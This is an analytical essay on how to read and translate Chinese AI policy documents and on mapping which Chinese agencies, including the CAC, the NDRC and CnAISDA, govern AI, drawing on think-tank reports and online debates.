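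Party officials reuse fixed phrases, called *tifa*, so specialists compare texts for new wording, which may reflect a new policy. Drafts of the same document are even easier to compare. CSET noted that, between October 2023 and early 2024, a technical document on generative AI gained a clause requiring companies to assess the security of their hardware supply chain. An early draft had also mentioned long-term risks, including AI systems that deceive people or help make biological weapons, but the first draft of the national standard based on the document left those risks out.

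The omission could mean that the drafters had lost interest in catastrophic risk, or that they thought a compliance standard for chatbots was the wrong place to address it. A reader can't tell which from the two drafts alone and has to look at other documents, such as the AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0 of September 2025, which does cover such risks.

### A ladder of authority

Chinese texts on AI differ greatly in how much weight they have. From the highest authority to the lowest, they run roughly as follows.

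- Top leadership: Xi Jinping and the Politburo set priorities for everyone below them. Even the topic of a study session can signal what senior leaders think is important, according to the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. The April 2025 session was the first on AI since 2018, and CSET points out that Xi mentioned AI risks and called for new laws and risk monitoring.
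- State Council plans: these give ministries and provinces goals to work towards. Examples are the 2017 plan and the AI+ initiative of 2025, which CSET's *Deepening the Implementation of the "Artificial Intelligence+" Initiative* describes as encouraging faster adoption in virtually every industry.
- Ministry plans and rules: the industry ministry followed the 2017 plan with a three-year action plan for bringing AI into manufacturing, which DigiChina's *Translation: Chinese Government Outlines AI Ambitions Through 2020* made available in English. Rules from a regulator such as the CAC go further and bind companies.
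- Technical standards: these tell companies in detail how to comply. CSET's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence* is a translation of a finished national standard. CSET doubts that officials can enforce its stricter measures, because Chinese AI companies compete so fiercely and release new models so quickly.
- State media: in March 2024 the Global Times reported that China would find its own technological path in general AI. The prediction came from a national political adviser, and a careless reader could easily attribute it to the government.
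- Think tanks: the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a research institute under the industry ministry, wrote a white paper on AI-generated content. CSIS notes that it did so before ChatGPT came out, so it is poor evidence of what the ministry thought afterwards.
- Individual scholars: Tan (2018), in *Read What Top Chinese Officials Are Hearing About AI Competition and Policy*, is the text of a lecture on AI's development and social impact by Tan Tieniu, a professor of computer vision.

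A text's place on the ladder is only a starting point for judging how much it matters, because its audience and level of detail matter too. Tan gave his lecture to the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress, China's legislature, so more powerful people heard it than read most think-tank reports. A speech by Xi can change what thousands of officials work on, but an engineer would find out which tests to run from a standard, which a far less powerful committee writes.

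Foreign readers often mistakenly treat a text from one level of authority as evidence about another, for example by quoting a scholar's article to show what ministers think.

### Anquan: safety or security

The Chinese word *anquan* (安全) covers both "safety" and "security". In English, AI safety suggests preventing accidents and loss of control, while AI security suggests keeping out spies and hackers, so the translator's choice of word changes what the Chinese government seems to be promising.

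The choice between "safety" and "security" became an issue as soon as China's 2017 AI plan was available in English. DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017) has a section on building an "AI security supervision and evaluation system". Wei Dai, commenting on the LessWrong post *China's Plan to 'Lead' in AI* (fortyeridania, 2017), objected that the translators had used "security" throughout that section without considering which word suited the context. Wei Dai's own translation had "AI safety supervision and evaluation system" as the heading and an "AI safety monitoring and early warning mechanism" in the text.

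In both translations, the passage gives employment as the short-term concern and social ethics as the long-term one, although the new version sounds like something a researcher worried about advanced AI might have drafted. Wei Dai's wording was better, but it still wasn't a promise to guard against loss of control.

CSET's translators face the same choice with the generative AI documents. The official English title of one says "security", but CSET mostly used "safety" because the text is mainly about accidents and unforeseen problems, not deliberate abuse or sabotage. This rule is sensible, but it can also mislead. CSET's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, a translation of a draft national standard, comes with a note that the standard is mostly about stopping AI from producing content the Party finds objectionable, including pornography, defamation,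 and criticism of the Party's monopoly on power. Chinese regulators call this *anquan* as well. The usual English term is "content security", meaning keeping AI output within political and legal limits, which neither "safety" nor "security" conveys alone.

In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Huawei, signed a pledge on AI *anquan*, which the official English version translates as "AI safety and security". Scott Singer of Carnegie saw the pledge as evidence that Chinese and international views on safeguards against catastrophic risk are very similar. Alex Colville of the China Media Project, which studies Chinese media and political language, replied in 2025 that Western readers were imagining a convergence.

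Colville compared the pledge with standards that China issued in March 2025. Both involve "red-teaming", which means trying to get a model to misbehave. Under the standards, a company must keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, update it at least monthly, and cover 31 risks, starting with violations of "core socialist values". A set of sample questions, partly written by a body that helped draft the standards, lists advocacy of human rights as a possible threat to state power. Ten of the 17 companies had contributed to the standards. Colville also asked chatbots from Zhipu, Alibaba and DeepSeek to recommend exchange programmes for preserving Uyghur culture. Zhipu's and DeepSeek's recommended none and praised the government's work instead. Alibaba's named some but added government-sponsored initiatives.

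This is good evidence that *anquan* in Chinese regulation includes censorship, and that the companies comply. It is weaker evidence of what signatories meant by *anquan* in the pledge. Any company that wants to offer a chatbot in China has to follow the content rules, so helping to write them reveals little about what else it tests for. A company can block questions about Uyghur culture and also check whether its model helps people make pathogens. A reader needs a signatory's test results, or at least the list of risks it tests for, to know what it meant by the word.

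Official English names also need checking against the Chinese. CnAISDA, which China presents as its counterpart to foreign AI safety institutes, is called the China AI Safety and Development Association in English. Its Chinese name, which Carnegie Endowment (2025) prints beside the English one, puts development before safety and describes a research network, not an association. The English name appears to have been chosen for foreign visitors, who would be looking for the word "safety". The different order is a reason to look at what the network does before drawing conclusions from its name, though it doesn't prove that the safety work is insincere.

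### The Chinese term for AGI

The phrase 通用人工智能 (*tongyong rengong zhineng*) combines a word for "general" or "general-purpose" with the ordinary term for AI. Fynn Heide explains in a footnote to *Beijing Policy Interest in General Artificial Intelligence is Growing* that translators render it as "artificial general intelligence", "general artificial intelligence" or "general-purpose artificial intelligence", depending on the context. A chatbot that can translate, write code and summarise reports is already general-purpose AI, but AGI would have to match human abilities.

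In late April 2023 the Politburo said that China should attach importance to developing 通用人工智能 and to preventing risks. Heide translated the phrase as "general artificial intelligence", while the South China Morning Post wrote "artificial general intelligence". ChinaTalk's *Xi Talks AGI + The UK’s S&T Policy Renaissance* said that this appeared to be the first time "AGI" had featured in a statement attributed to Xi. Of the three, only Heide, in a footnote, says that the Politburo might have meant systems like ChatGPT. Heide also quotes a definition from the state-run Economic Daily, which described a system with "universality, autonomy, creativity, and learning capability". That is more than a good chatbot, but the definition doesn't mention matching humans, so it doesn't settle what the Politburo meant.

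The policies that followed clarify the term's meaning more than the definition does. Within weeks, the Beijing city government issued measures with 通用人工智能 in their title. According to China Justice Observer, they provided for a public computing centre, open training data, work on large models, and applications in government services and medicine. Most of this fits "general-purpose AI" well. But the city also wanted research on reasoning, on aligning models with human intent, and on new routes to 通用人工智能 through robotics and brain-inspired systems. Officials who already had large models would hardly need new routes to general-purpose AI, so "AGI" is the better translation in that passage. The term seems to have both meanings within one document.

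The strongest case for translating the Chinese term as AGI is *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing’s AI Strategy*, published in October 2025 by the Jamestown Foundation, a Washington think tank. It traces the term from the 2017 plan through city and provincial programmes to national policy. Its best example is the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, set up in 2020 with support from the city and the science ministry. The institute's task is to build agents with core human cognitive abilities, which is clearly closer to AGI than to improving office assistants.

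Other parts of the foundation's argument depend on the translation. It counts contests in Inner Mongolia and Anhui as steps towards AGI, although their Chinese titles, which it also translates, describe competitions in the *application* of general AI. More than 120 companies took part in the Inner Mongolia contest, presumably to show what they could do with existing models. The foundation also quotes the 2017 plan's call for AI with "strong generalization capabilities" as an early sign of the AGI goal. In machine learning, generalisation usually means performing well on data not seen in training.

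The foundation contradicts itself about 2017. It quotes a line from that year's plan that contains the characters 通用人工智能, then says that policy in 2017 and 2018 did not use the term. DigiChina had translated the same line as "data-driven common AI data models and theories", which hides the possible reference to AGI and mistranslates "mathematical models" as "data models". Someone searching DigiChina's version for "general AI" would miss the line, while a reader of the foundation's version could easily overestimate the importance of one item in a long list of research topics.

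### The 2017 plan and its 2030 goal

Foreign readers remember the 2017 plan for its 2030 goal. In DigiChina's translation, China's AI theories, technologies and applications should reach world-leading levels by then, "making China the world's primary AI innovation center". The Diplomat's *China’s AI Agenda Advances* (2018) has "premier" instead of "primary". China Justice Observer omits the centre and says that Chinese AI will "generally be world-leading".

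"Premier" suggests first place, but the Chinese adjective, *zhuyao* (主要), means "main" or "major". Chinese has no articles, so "a major AI innovation centre of the world" is also a possible translation. A reader who saw only that version would be unlikely to think that China had announced a bid for supremacy. A competitive reading was still reasonable, because the plan also describes AI as a new focus of international competition and calls for building a first-mover advantage and occupying the "commanding heights" of the technology. The plan doesn't contain a deadline for AGI or a goal of shutting other countries out.

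The drafters also wrote frankly that China lacked major original results in basic theory, algorithms and high-end chips, and had far too few top researchers. Their measurable targets for 2030 were economic: a core AI industry worth more than 1 trillion yuan (about $150 billion at the time) and related industries worth more than 10 trillion yuan.

The plan's translators disagreed about what it meant, and *China's Plan to 'Lead' in AI* (Creemers, Triolo and colleagues, 2017) contains three separate readings. Rogier Creemers, of the Leiden Asia Centre, thought the plan was "not a moonshot", because it lacked a single clear objective and was more like a child's Christmas list. He thought the drafters had included some phrases only to soothe rival parts of the bureaucracy. But he also warned against dismissing the plan as paperwork, since officials had spent political capital on it, and against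 seeing it merely as a ploy for world domination, since its main concern was China's own problems, such as the cost of healthcare for an ageing population.

Paul Triolo and Graham Webster looked at who stood to gain from the plan. They thought the Ministry of Science and Technology, which was losing influence, was using AI to stay relevant, and noted that the plan gave the ministry a new office to carry it out. They expected Chinese companies to be among the world leaders in several applications by 2030, but doubted that a government plan would be the reason. Elsa Kania took the plan's ambition more literally. She pointed to its detailed research agenda, funding and military uses, and thought China might surpass the United States.

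These readings disagree about intent and capacity, so a better translation would not have resolved the disagreement. Later events have supported parts of each. China has come close enough to the American frontier that Kania's forecast looks far-sighted, but companies such as DeepSeek and Alibaba built its leading models, much as Triolo and Webster expected.

Outside this small group, readers were less careful. The Diplomat complained in 2018 that accounts of China's rise in AI were often "hyped and sensationalized". Triolo and Goodrich (2018), in *From Riding a Wave to Full Steam Ahead*, called the 2030 goal attention-grabbing and noted that Chinese technology giants had been investing heavily in AI well before the government set any targets. At the same time, Ding was correcting the mistaken view that the goal marked the start of China's effort.

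Readers are still unsure what the plan's drafters meant when they promised to study common international problems "such as robot alienation". Wei Dai explained that the Chinese word for "alienation" normally refers to Marx's theory, but that its characters literally mean "different" and "transform". He guessed that the drafters might have meant robots developing values alien to ours. A friend of another commenter thought the phrase meant people losing their jobs to robots. An online search for it found little besides the plan itself, so there was no earlier wording to compare it with. It is safest to translate the phrase literally, though the result is awkward, and to note that its meaning is uncertain.

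### The 2023 LessWrong dispute

In April 2023 China's internet regulator proposed rules for generative AI, and some people in the field took them as a sign that Beijing might join a treaty to limit AI. *My Assessment of the Chinese AI Safety Community* (Lao Mein, 2023), a LessWrong post by a user in China, dismissed this as wishful thinking by people who didn't understand the country. It called the proposal "a PR statement" that nobody in China was talking about. Lao Mein later complained that the optimists had needed Google Translate to read it.

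The post's second argument is better, but it doesn't fit well with the first. Lao Mein wrote that even if the rules became law, they would only show that Beijing saw AI as a near-term threat to stability. Similarly, a country can regulate its nuclear power stations without offering to give up nuclear weapons.

Some commenters with experience of China agreed with much of this. Others objected that the post had almost no evidence and no links to Chinese newspapers or other sources a reader could check. One asked why the regulator would propose rules that made large models harder to train if it saw no reason to slow down. The same commenter thought the requirements on training data could stop Chinese companies from building models like GPT-4. When Lao Mein answered that Chinese experts didn't yet consider AI risk a real issue, someone asked in response whether the regulator's staff would say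 so publicly if they thought it was.

One commenter accepted Lao Mein's account of Beijing's motives but drew the opposite conclusion. If the Party fears that chatbots will upset social stability, the commenter argued, it should fear American chatbots too. It might therefore gladly accept an American offer to stop training bigger models if China did the same, even if it didn't care about human extinction. Lao Mein replied that China wanted to win rather than tie, and that chatbots were not much of a threat because Chinese users must register with real identification before posting online.

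Later evidence counts against the "PR" claim. The regulator built a working system, and by 2025, according to Colville, a company had to file a model with the CAC and meet its standards before legally launching it in China. But those standards put political risks first, which supports Lao Mein's point about stability. The commenter who expected the data rules to block powerful models was wrong, as Chinese companies have since trained models far more capable than GPT-4.

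Lao Mein also overgeneralized about the experts. Huang Tiejun, then a leader of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, had signed an open letter that spring calling for a six-month pause on training models more powerful than GPT-4. By 2025 the subject had also reached higher levels of authority. Xi called for risk monitoring at the April study session, and the Carnegie Endowment reports that China had begun to talk more concretely about catastrophic risks and international coordination. None of this commits China to limiting training. It also doesn't refute the argument about a self-interested bargain, because Washington is not known to have offered one.

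So the poster was right to doubt that a domestic rule showed willingness to sign a treaty, but wrong to treat the rule as empty. Living in China evidently helped the poster understand the regulator's motives, but it was no substitute for checking what the regulator did next.

### Scientists under political constraint

Chinese scientists who speak about AI risk can't say everything they think. *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?*, a 2026 Substack essay, suggests how to interpret their statements. Prudent people avoid contradicting Party guidelines, and prominent ones sometimes repeat a message on instruction. But where the leadership hasn't settled on a position, experts have considerable freedom to comment on their own subject, and what they choose to say is some indication of what they think.

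The same sentence can mean different things at different times. A scientist who warned in 2015 about losing control of AI was raising the subject unprompted. One who gives the same warning after Xi Jinping called for risk monitoring may be sincere, but may also be following the leadership. Silence is always hard to interpret because readers can't tell whether it reflects agreement or caution.

How far a statement can be trusted also depends on its audience. Lao Mein warned that Chinese scientists know which reassuring phrases help to get a paper into a Western journal. That is a good reason to discount English-language papers, but it applies less to the essay's evidence, which is mostly Chinese texts on Chinese platforms, including many speeches to purely Chinese audiences. Nobody made much effort to bring these texts to foreigners' attention, which suggests that they were not meant to deceive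 them. Anyone who could read the speeches could also have corrected Thomas Mahnken, an American defence analyst, who told Congress in June 2025 that he suspected there was "no parallel conversation" about AI risks in China.

A long record makes a statement more credible, and so does behaviour that matches it. In 2015 Huang wrote about machines surpassing the human brain, and in 2021 he co-authored a paper on the risks of AGI, so his interest in the subject began before ChatGPT made it fashionable. His position has shifted, though. In a 2025 interview he said that the answer to a sharp spear was a stronger shield, not a blunter spear. The Beijing academy, which he chairs, has produced little safety research.

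Zhou Bowen, who heads the Shanghai AI Laboratory, came to the subject later but has put more resources into it. He argues that safety and capability should advance at the same rate, and his laboratory does some of China's best work on testing models for dangerous abilities. Even there, the slogans overstate the research. Zhou speaks of making AI safe by design, but according to the essay, the training method for his laboratory's SafeWork-R1 model is not fundamentally different from the standard one.

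Scientists can also have ordinary commercial motives. Zhang Bo of Tsinghua University, one of the founders of AI research in China, said in 2022 that people had already lost control of neural networks while machines were still rather unintelligent. He is chief scientist of RealAI, a company that sells AI security products, so he has a financial reason to stress the danger. He may still be right, and a reader would be just as cautious about the same claim from an American in his position.

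The essay covers three scientists chosen partly because they are unusually outspoken about safety. Their statements show that influential people in China discuss AI risks in public, but not how many of their colleagues agree. A survey would measure that better than more quotations would.

### What machine translation can replace

Software can now translate a Chinese regulation into readable English within seconds, which removes much of the delay that left the 2024 standards guidelines untranslated for 15 months. It also lets readers check human translators, who also make mistakes. The Chinese headline of Xinhua's report on the April 2025 study session ends with a call for the "healthy and orderly" development of AI. Geopolitechs' *China Sets Ambitious Agenda for AI in High-Level CPC Politburo Study* includes both adjectives, but CSET's headline has only "orderly". A reader who knows no Chinese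 could find the missing word by pasting the headline into a translation program. The error in DigiChina's 2017 translation, which has "data models" instead of "mathematical models", would be just as easy to find.

Knowing what the words imply is harder than translating them. In 2026 the LessWrong post *China declares AGI development to be a part of 5-year plan* quoted an accurate English translation of a sentence in the new Five-Year Plan about exploring development paths for "general artificial intelligence". The poster may have been wrong to take the phrase to mean AGI, "the most important invention in the history of mankind", and to conclude from its brief mention that the planners probably didn't understand it.

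A commenter pointed out that the phrase had been in Chinese AI plans since 2017 and linked to an argument that "general-purpose" was the better translation. The poster replied that this "certainly changes things". The commenter later called the phrase "genuinely ambiguous" and said they would hesitate to draw the poster's conclusion from a machine translation alone. Making the correction required knowing the term's history but not necessarily reading Chinese, since the argument was available in English.

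This case favours machine translation, although Messingschlager argues that software flattens the political meaning of Chinese texts. Even a flawless human translator would have faced the same ambiguity. A program that gave all three English versions, with a note on how officials had used the term before, would have served the reader better than a single confident translation by a person. Language models can already write such notes on request, but a reader has to suspect a problem before asking, and then has to check the answer.

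Software helps little with the other steps. It can't translate the final training-data standard if nobody outside China has a copy. An accurate translation of a draft doesn't show whether officials later changed it or how strictly they enforce it. CSET's translators add notes on the issuing body, changes since earlier drafts and competing English titles, and for a policy argument these notes are often more useful than the translation.

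The choice of software could matter too, because Colville's tests suggest that chatbots approved for use in China may slip the official position into answers on sensitive subjects. He didn't test them as translators, so it isn't clear whether their translations have the same slant. Still, someone who asks such a model to summarise a dispute about Xinjiang or Taiwan would be wise to compare its summary with another model's.

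The Beijing office of NEDO, a Japanese government agency for energy and industrial technology, published a provisional Japanese translation of the 2017 plan and told readers always to consult the Chinese original before quoting the text or relying on it for an important decision. That advice still holds. A policy analyst who doesn't read Chinese can now partly follow it by running the key sentence of the original through two or three translation programs. If the translations differ on a word that the argument depends on, the analyst needs to ask a specialist.

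## Working out which Chinese bodies decide on AI

It isn't clear which Chinese body could order a company to stop training a dangerous model and check that the company obeyed. China has no agency created to evaluate the risks of the most advanced AI, and at least eight existing bodies, from the internet regulator to the army, have some claim to a role.

In May 2026 Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to start government talks on AI. Sheehan's *Who should the U.S. Talk to in China on AI?* responded by mapping the agencies involved and the leaders above them. Sheehan warns that outsiders find the agencies' turf wars very hard to understand, and that parts of the map are informed speculation. Some dashed lines on the map show control that exists on paper but not in practice, and others show the reverse. To draw such a map, a specialist must combine several kinds of evidence, any of which can mislead.

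### Clues to where authority lies

Formal reporting lines are the easiest evidence to find, but researchers have to trace them through the Party as well as the state. The CAC, the internet regulator, is also the office of a Party body, the Central Cyberspace Affairs Commission. Xi used to chair this commission, and his chief of staff, Cai Qi, now does. Sheehan calls this "a quite direct line to real power". A reporting line shows whom an agency can reach, but not how often that person takes its advice.

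Signatures on regulations give another clue. Several agencies usually sign a Chinese AI rule, with the lead author first. Since mid-2023 the NDRC, the economic planning agency, has been the second signatory on key AI regulations. Sheehan offers this as evidence that top leaders gave it the job of coordinating AI policy, though they never announced it. But Chinese documents often list ministries in order of protocol, in which the NDRC ranks high, so its signing at all may matter more than its place. China's account of the May 2024 AI talks with the United States listed the science ministry before both the NDRC and the CAC, even though the NDRC had apparently become the coordinator about a year earlier.

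Reorganisations are stronger evidence, because they usually move power from one agency to another. In 2023 the leadership created the National Data Administration under the NDRC to encourage the economic use of data. This took some power from the CAC, which had concentrated on regulating data. In the same year the Party revived its Central Science and Technology Commission and had the science ministry serve as its office. The ministry gave up peripheral work such as agricultural science.

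Officials' careers show ties that an organization chart leaves out. He Lifeng, a vice premier, spent years at the NDRC as vice-chair and then chair, and his protégé Zheng Shanjie now runs it. He Lifeng therefore probably still has influence there, although the NDRC is formally in the portfolio of Ding Xuexiang, who outranks him. Sheehan also notes that the first head of the National Data Administration came from the CAC, "perhaps as a political compromise", but the leadership may simply have wanted someone who knew data policy, and such people worked at the CAC.

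Interviews can fill gaps in the written record, but readers can't check them. Sheehan says he has heard, but can't confirm, that one of the NDRC's vice-chairs leads a cross-government working group on AI. People at the science ministry describe their ministry as "the OSTP of China", after the White House's science policy office. That may be accurate, but the ministry has just lost some of its duties, so its officials have a reason to make its new role sound important.

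A systematic search of published sources is easier for others to repeat. In *Chinese AISI Counterparts*, written for the think tank IAPS, Elmgren and Guest (2024) looked for Chinese bodies that did similar work to the American and British AI safety institutes (AISIs), which test advanced models for dangerous abilities. They went through a fixed set of English-language reports, including some of Sheehan's, then searched Google, the Chinese search engine Sogou and Chinese government websites for "AI safety" combined with words such as "evaluation", "standards" and "international cooperation". To be included, a body had to do at least one of these kinds of work and have close government ties.

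This method finds bodies that publish work on AI safety, which are not necessarily the ones that make decisions. It missed the NDRC because the NDRC didn't test models and had never announced its coordinating role. A researcher needed to notice the NDRC's signature on the regulations or talk to someone who knew of that role.

### What each agency does and could discuss

Sheehan suggests a different topic of conversation for each of the main agencies:

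| Agency | Leaders or Party body above it | Topic it is best placed to discuss |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) | Cai Qi, through the Central Cyberspace Affairs Commission | Mandatory testing and standards for advanced models |
| National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC) | He Lifeng, Ding Xuexiang and Premier Li Qiang | AI policy as a whole |
| Ministry of Science and Technology | Ding Xuexiang, through the Central Science and Technology Commission | The direction of AI research and its long-term effects |
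| Ministry of Industry and Information Technology | Zhang Guoqing, a vice premier | Uses of AI in industry and the related standards |
| Ministry of Foreign Affairs | The Central Foreign Affairs Commission | International and multilateral governance |

The CAC has the clearest power over individual models, because it reviews them before public launch. Elmgren and Guest thought it would probably be the body to block an unsafe model. But this power is over release, so it wouldn't necessarily help the CAC stop a company that was still training a model or using one only in-house.

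For most of the past five years the CAC has mainly checked models for political content. More recently, two bodies beneath it have begun to deal with a wider range of risks: TC260, a standards committee, and CNCERT, which coordinates responses to cyber attacks. Sheehan expects TC260's working group on AI safety to become important in how the party-state understands the risks of advanced models, although he notes that the group is still new. The CAC's head, Zhuang Rongwen, is also a deputy head of the Party's Propaganda Department, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* (2026).

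The NDRC became involved in AI through computing infrastructure, including a project to process data from eastern China in data centres in the country's west. After ChatGPT appeared, the gap with the United States alarmed China's leaders, and they reconsidered how tightly to control technology companies. They apparently asked the NDRC to coordinate AI policy at that point. It now also leads the AI+ initiative to speed up AI adoption. Sheehan doesn't know how much the NDRC's ties to three senior leaders matter, but he is inclined to think they would make it a more useful counterpart. Asia Society points out that the NDRC is not primarily a technical agency and is more concerned with data centres and industrial policy than with the safety of advanced models.

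The Ministry of Science and Technology probably wrote the 2017 AI plan and certainly led its implementation. Its role in regulation has since shrunk. It led the early push for ethics reviews of sensitive research, including AI, but the industry ministry took the lead on the final regulation in 2025. The science ministry still advises top leaders and helps fund major projects, so Sheehan recommends talking to it about where AI is heading.

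Outsiders can easily read too much into China's choice of envoy. China sent Wu Zhaohui, a science vice-minister and former AI scientist, to the first AI Safety Summit, which Britain held in November 2023. For the Paris summit of February 2025, Sheehan names Zhang Guoqing, the vice premier who oversees the industry ministry, while Asia Society mentions a science vice-minister. Both could have attended, but a reader of only one account might draw the wrong conclusion about which ministry was in charge. Sheehan adds that Chinese leaders thought Britain had invited them at the last minute, whereas France invited them early and at leader level. The Paris envoy's higher rank may therefore reflect the invitation more than any change in Beijing.

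The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology signs the CAC's AI regulations and does much of the technical work behind them. It relies on subordinate bodies such as the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), which has evaluated AI systems since 2018. Asia Society says that Zhang's responsibilities give him influence over computing infrastructure and the rules on buying foreign AI chips for state systems.

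At the Ministry of Foreign Affairs, the Department of Arms Control coordinates work on AI, and its head is called the "coordinator for AI affairs". Sheehan would prefer that this department lead the Chinese side in AI talks, rather than the department for North America and Oceania, which led it in 2024. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* also says that the officials who led in 2024 did not usually handle technical negotiations on AI. Asia Society doubts that arms control is a good model, because talks on testing and releasing commercial products would affect large economic interests that missile talks did not.

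### Power without foreign contacts, and the reverse

Sheehan's main finding is that the people best placed to talk to Americans often have little real power in the Chinese system, and that powerful people often lack the experience or inclination to talk to foreigners. The Foreign Ministry and the CAC are the clearest examples. Diplomats meet foreigners regularly, but Asia Society says their ministry has neither the rank nor the budget to direct the agencies that manage AI. The CAC can keep a product off the market and has a short route to Xi's chief of staff. It dealt extensively with American technology companies in the early 2010s, when they still hoped to enter the Chinese market, but as far as Sheehan knows, it has little experience discussing technical rules with foreign officials.

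He Lifeng is an exception. He sits on the Politburo and regularly negotiates on trade with the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, but he may lack knowledge of AI. Asia Society describes a similar problem in both countries, an "expertise-authority gap" between the people who can test a model and the people who can act on the results. In the United States, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation has the most experience of testing advanced models but can't stop a company from releasing one. A Chinese delegation therefore needs power at home, experience abroad and technical knowledge, and few people have all three.

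Specialists disagree about how to deal with an agency that has only some of these. In 2024 Elmgren and Guest called the CAC an "undesirable" counterpart because of its role in censorship, especially if a meeting might pass on information with military uses. Sheehan would let it lead a working group on testing. They disagree partly because their advice had different purposes. Elmgren and Guest were mostly advising safety institutes that wanted to exchange technical work, and helping a censor test models more thoroughly could help it censor. Sheehan was advising a government that wanted to discuss mandatory testing, and leaving out the agency that does the testing would make little sense.

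In September 2026, China's Commerce Ministry announced that He and Bessent had agreed to set up an AI dialogue within their trade talks and had held the first session, according to Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue*. United Daily News, a Taiwanese newspaper, reported that the two men had chaired the session together. Sheehan had named He as Bessent's most logical counterpart, but this was easy to predict because Bessent already seemed to be leading for the United States. Sheehan also thought the NDRC or the Foreign Ministry would probably lead the delegation. He considered the Ministry of Finance an outside possibility because one of its vice-ministers had reportedly helped to arrange the talks. The announcement didn't settle which of the three would do the work under He.

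### How China got an AI safety institute

The history of CnAISDA, China's counterpart to foreign AI safety institutes, shows these agencies competing over a new body. Britain and the United States announced their AI safety institutes at the 2023 summit, and China at first gave no sign that it would follow. In June 2024 the American physicist Max Tegmark raised the subject at the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence's annual conference, and several Chinese panellists were enthusiastic. In July the Party's Central Committee set a goal of creating an "AI safety supervision and regulation system", but did not say which risks it meant.

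The pressure from abroad was more specific, because the United States was about to host the first meeting of an International Network of AI Safety Institutes in San Francisco in November 2024. According to Sheehan, China didn't want to be left out, and foreign contacts said it would need its own institute even to be considered for an invitation. Some leading Chinese experts who were worried about AI safety began to press the government to set one up.

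The bureaucracy debated this through the late summer and autumn, and Sheehan was told that different parts of it competed to own the new institute. Some of the rivalry was public. Beijing and Shanghai each founded a body with "AI safety" in its name, and several websites claimed to represent a Chinese institute. In September Zeng Yi, a scientist at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, showed a slide at the United Nations that mentioned a "China AI Development and Safety Research Network". This is a literal translation of CnAISDA's Chinese name, so someone had apparently chosen it months before the launch.

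China had no official institute ready in time, and the network started in November with ten members and without China, although a few Chinese experts attended some of the meetings. China then chose to combine existing organisations rather than create a new one. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) argues that this let the government avoid choosing one organisation over the others. The eight organisations include Tsinghua and Peking universities, the Beijing Academy, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and CAICT. They do not include the safety bodies recently founded in Beijing and Shanghai, though Zeng, who leads the Beijing one, also works at a member institute.

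The oddest member is the China Center for Information Industry Development, which belongs to the industry ministry and had played little part in international discussions of AI. It coordinates more than 20 industry bodies, including the semiconductor association, and also works for the military industry. Singer and colleagues suggest that it might provide administrative support, or argue for development alongside members more concerned with safety.

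CnAISDA first appeared publicly on 11 February 2025, at a side event of the AI summit in Paris. Fu Ying, a former vice-minister of foreign affairs, wrote that CnAISDA had been "established with government support". A document shared at the event called on scientists and governments to agree on risks and red lines. The English version also called on them to "set early warning thresholds" for AI systems that might threaten human survival. The Chinese version calls for early warning about such systems but doesn't mention thresholds, which would have been a more definite commitment for its supporters.

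CnAISDA had no obvious means of setting thresholds. It appeared to have no separate staff, research teams or budget, and it used Tsinghua's telephone number and address. Britain's institute, by contrast, started with £50 million a year and had more than 100 full-time staff. Singer and colleagues concluded that CnAISDA's main function was to represent China abroad, and that the government probably backed it mostly to gain a place in international discussions. But they thought the launch had given its experts more influence at home.

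Foreign accounts of CnAISDA improved as more information came out:

- In October 2024 Elmgren and Guest had only rumours of a national institute. Of the five bodies they considered the most promising counterparts, four later joined CnAISDA, if Tsinghua's membership is taken to include its Institute for AI International Governance. Only the standards committee TC260 did not. They doubted the importance of a separate network that Zeng had announced, partly because its website was only in English. The same was later true of CnAISDA.
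- On 6 February 2025, five days before the launch, DigiChina's *What do we know about China’s new AI safety institute?* (2025) could list the members from CnAISDA's website but couldn't identify a leader. It offered three possible reasons for China's absence from San Francisco: slow bureaucracy, deliberate exclusion by the organisers, and fear of the embarrassment of founding an institute and then not being invited.
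- By June 2025 Singer and colleagues had done dozens of interviews for the Carnegie Endowment and consulted hundreds of Chinese media reports and Party documents. They could describe the rival bids, but named the NDRC only as a possible backer.
- In 2026 Sheehan wrote that he and others had been told CnAISDA was under the NDRC, though it was not formally part of the government. He supported parts of two of DigiChina's explanations, since foreigners had set a condition for joining and Chinese agencies had been slow to agree on how to meet it.

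These accounts agree on most points, but they are not fully independent. Elmgren and Guest wrote the IAPS report and were two of the three authors of the Carnegie paper, and Sheehan commented on a draft of that paper. The link to the NDRC rests on what unnamed people told Sheehan and others. He says it's unclear whether CnAISDA has any power beyond that of its members. Asia Society notes that several members test models while CnAISDA does not. It hopes that talks with the United States will lead Beijing to concentrate testing in a few of those members.

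### Bargaining agencies or central command

The rivalry over CnAISDA fits an old idea in political science. In *Policy Making in China* (1988), the American scholars Kenneth Lieberthal and Michel Oksenberg examined how China decided on large energy projects such as the Three Gorges dam. They found that authority below the top leaders was divided among ministries and provinces, many of which had equal rank and so couldn't give one another orders. A project needed the consent of many agencies, which could delay it or bargain for changes. Disputes they couldn't settle went to the top leaders. Lieberthal later called this system "fragmented authoritarianism".

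The opposing view is that Xi Jinping has centralised decisions by moving them from ministries to Party commissions that he or people close to him lead. In AI policy, the CAC and the science ministry both serve as offices of such commissions, and Sheehan says that real political power lies with the Party. The leadership also changed course quickly after ChatGPT. The CAC's draft generative AI rules of April 2023 were restrictive, but according to Singer and colleagues, the final version in July gave equal emphasis to development and safety. A powerful regulator would be unlikely to have softened its rules within three months if agencies could easily resist the centre.

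Bargaining between agencies could also explain what happened in those three months. The NDRC and other agencies concerned with growth may have gained a say in the rules and forced the CAC to compromise. A record of who asked for which changes would show which explanation is right, but Chinese agencies don't publish one.

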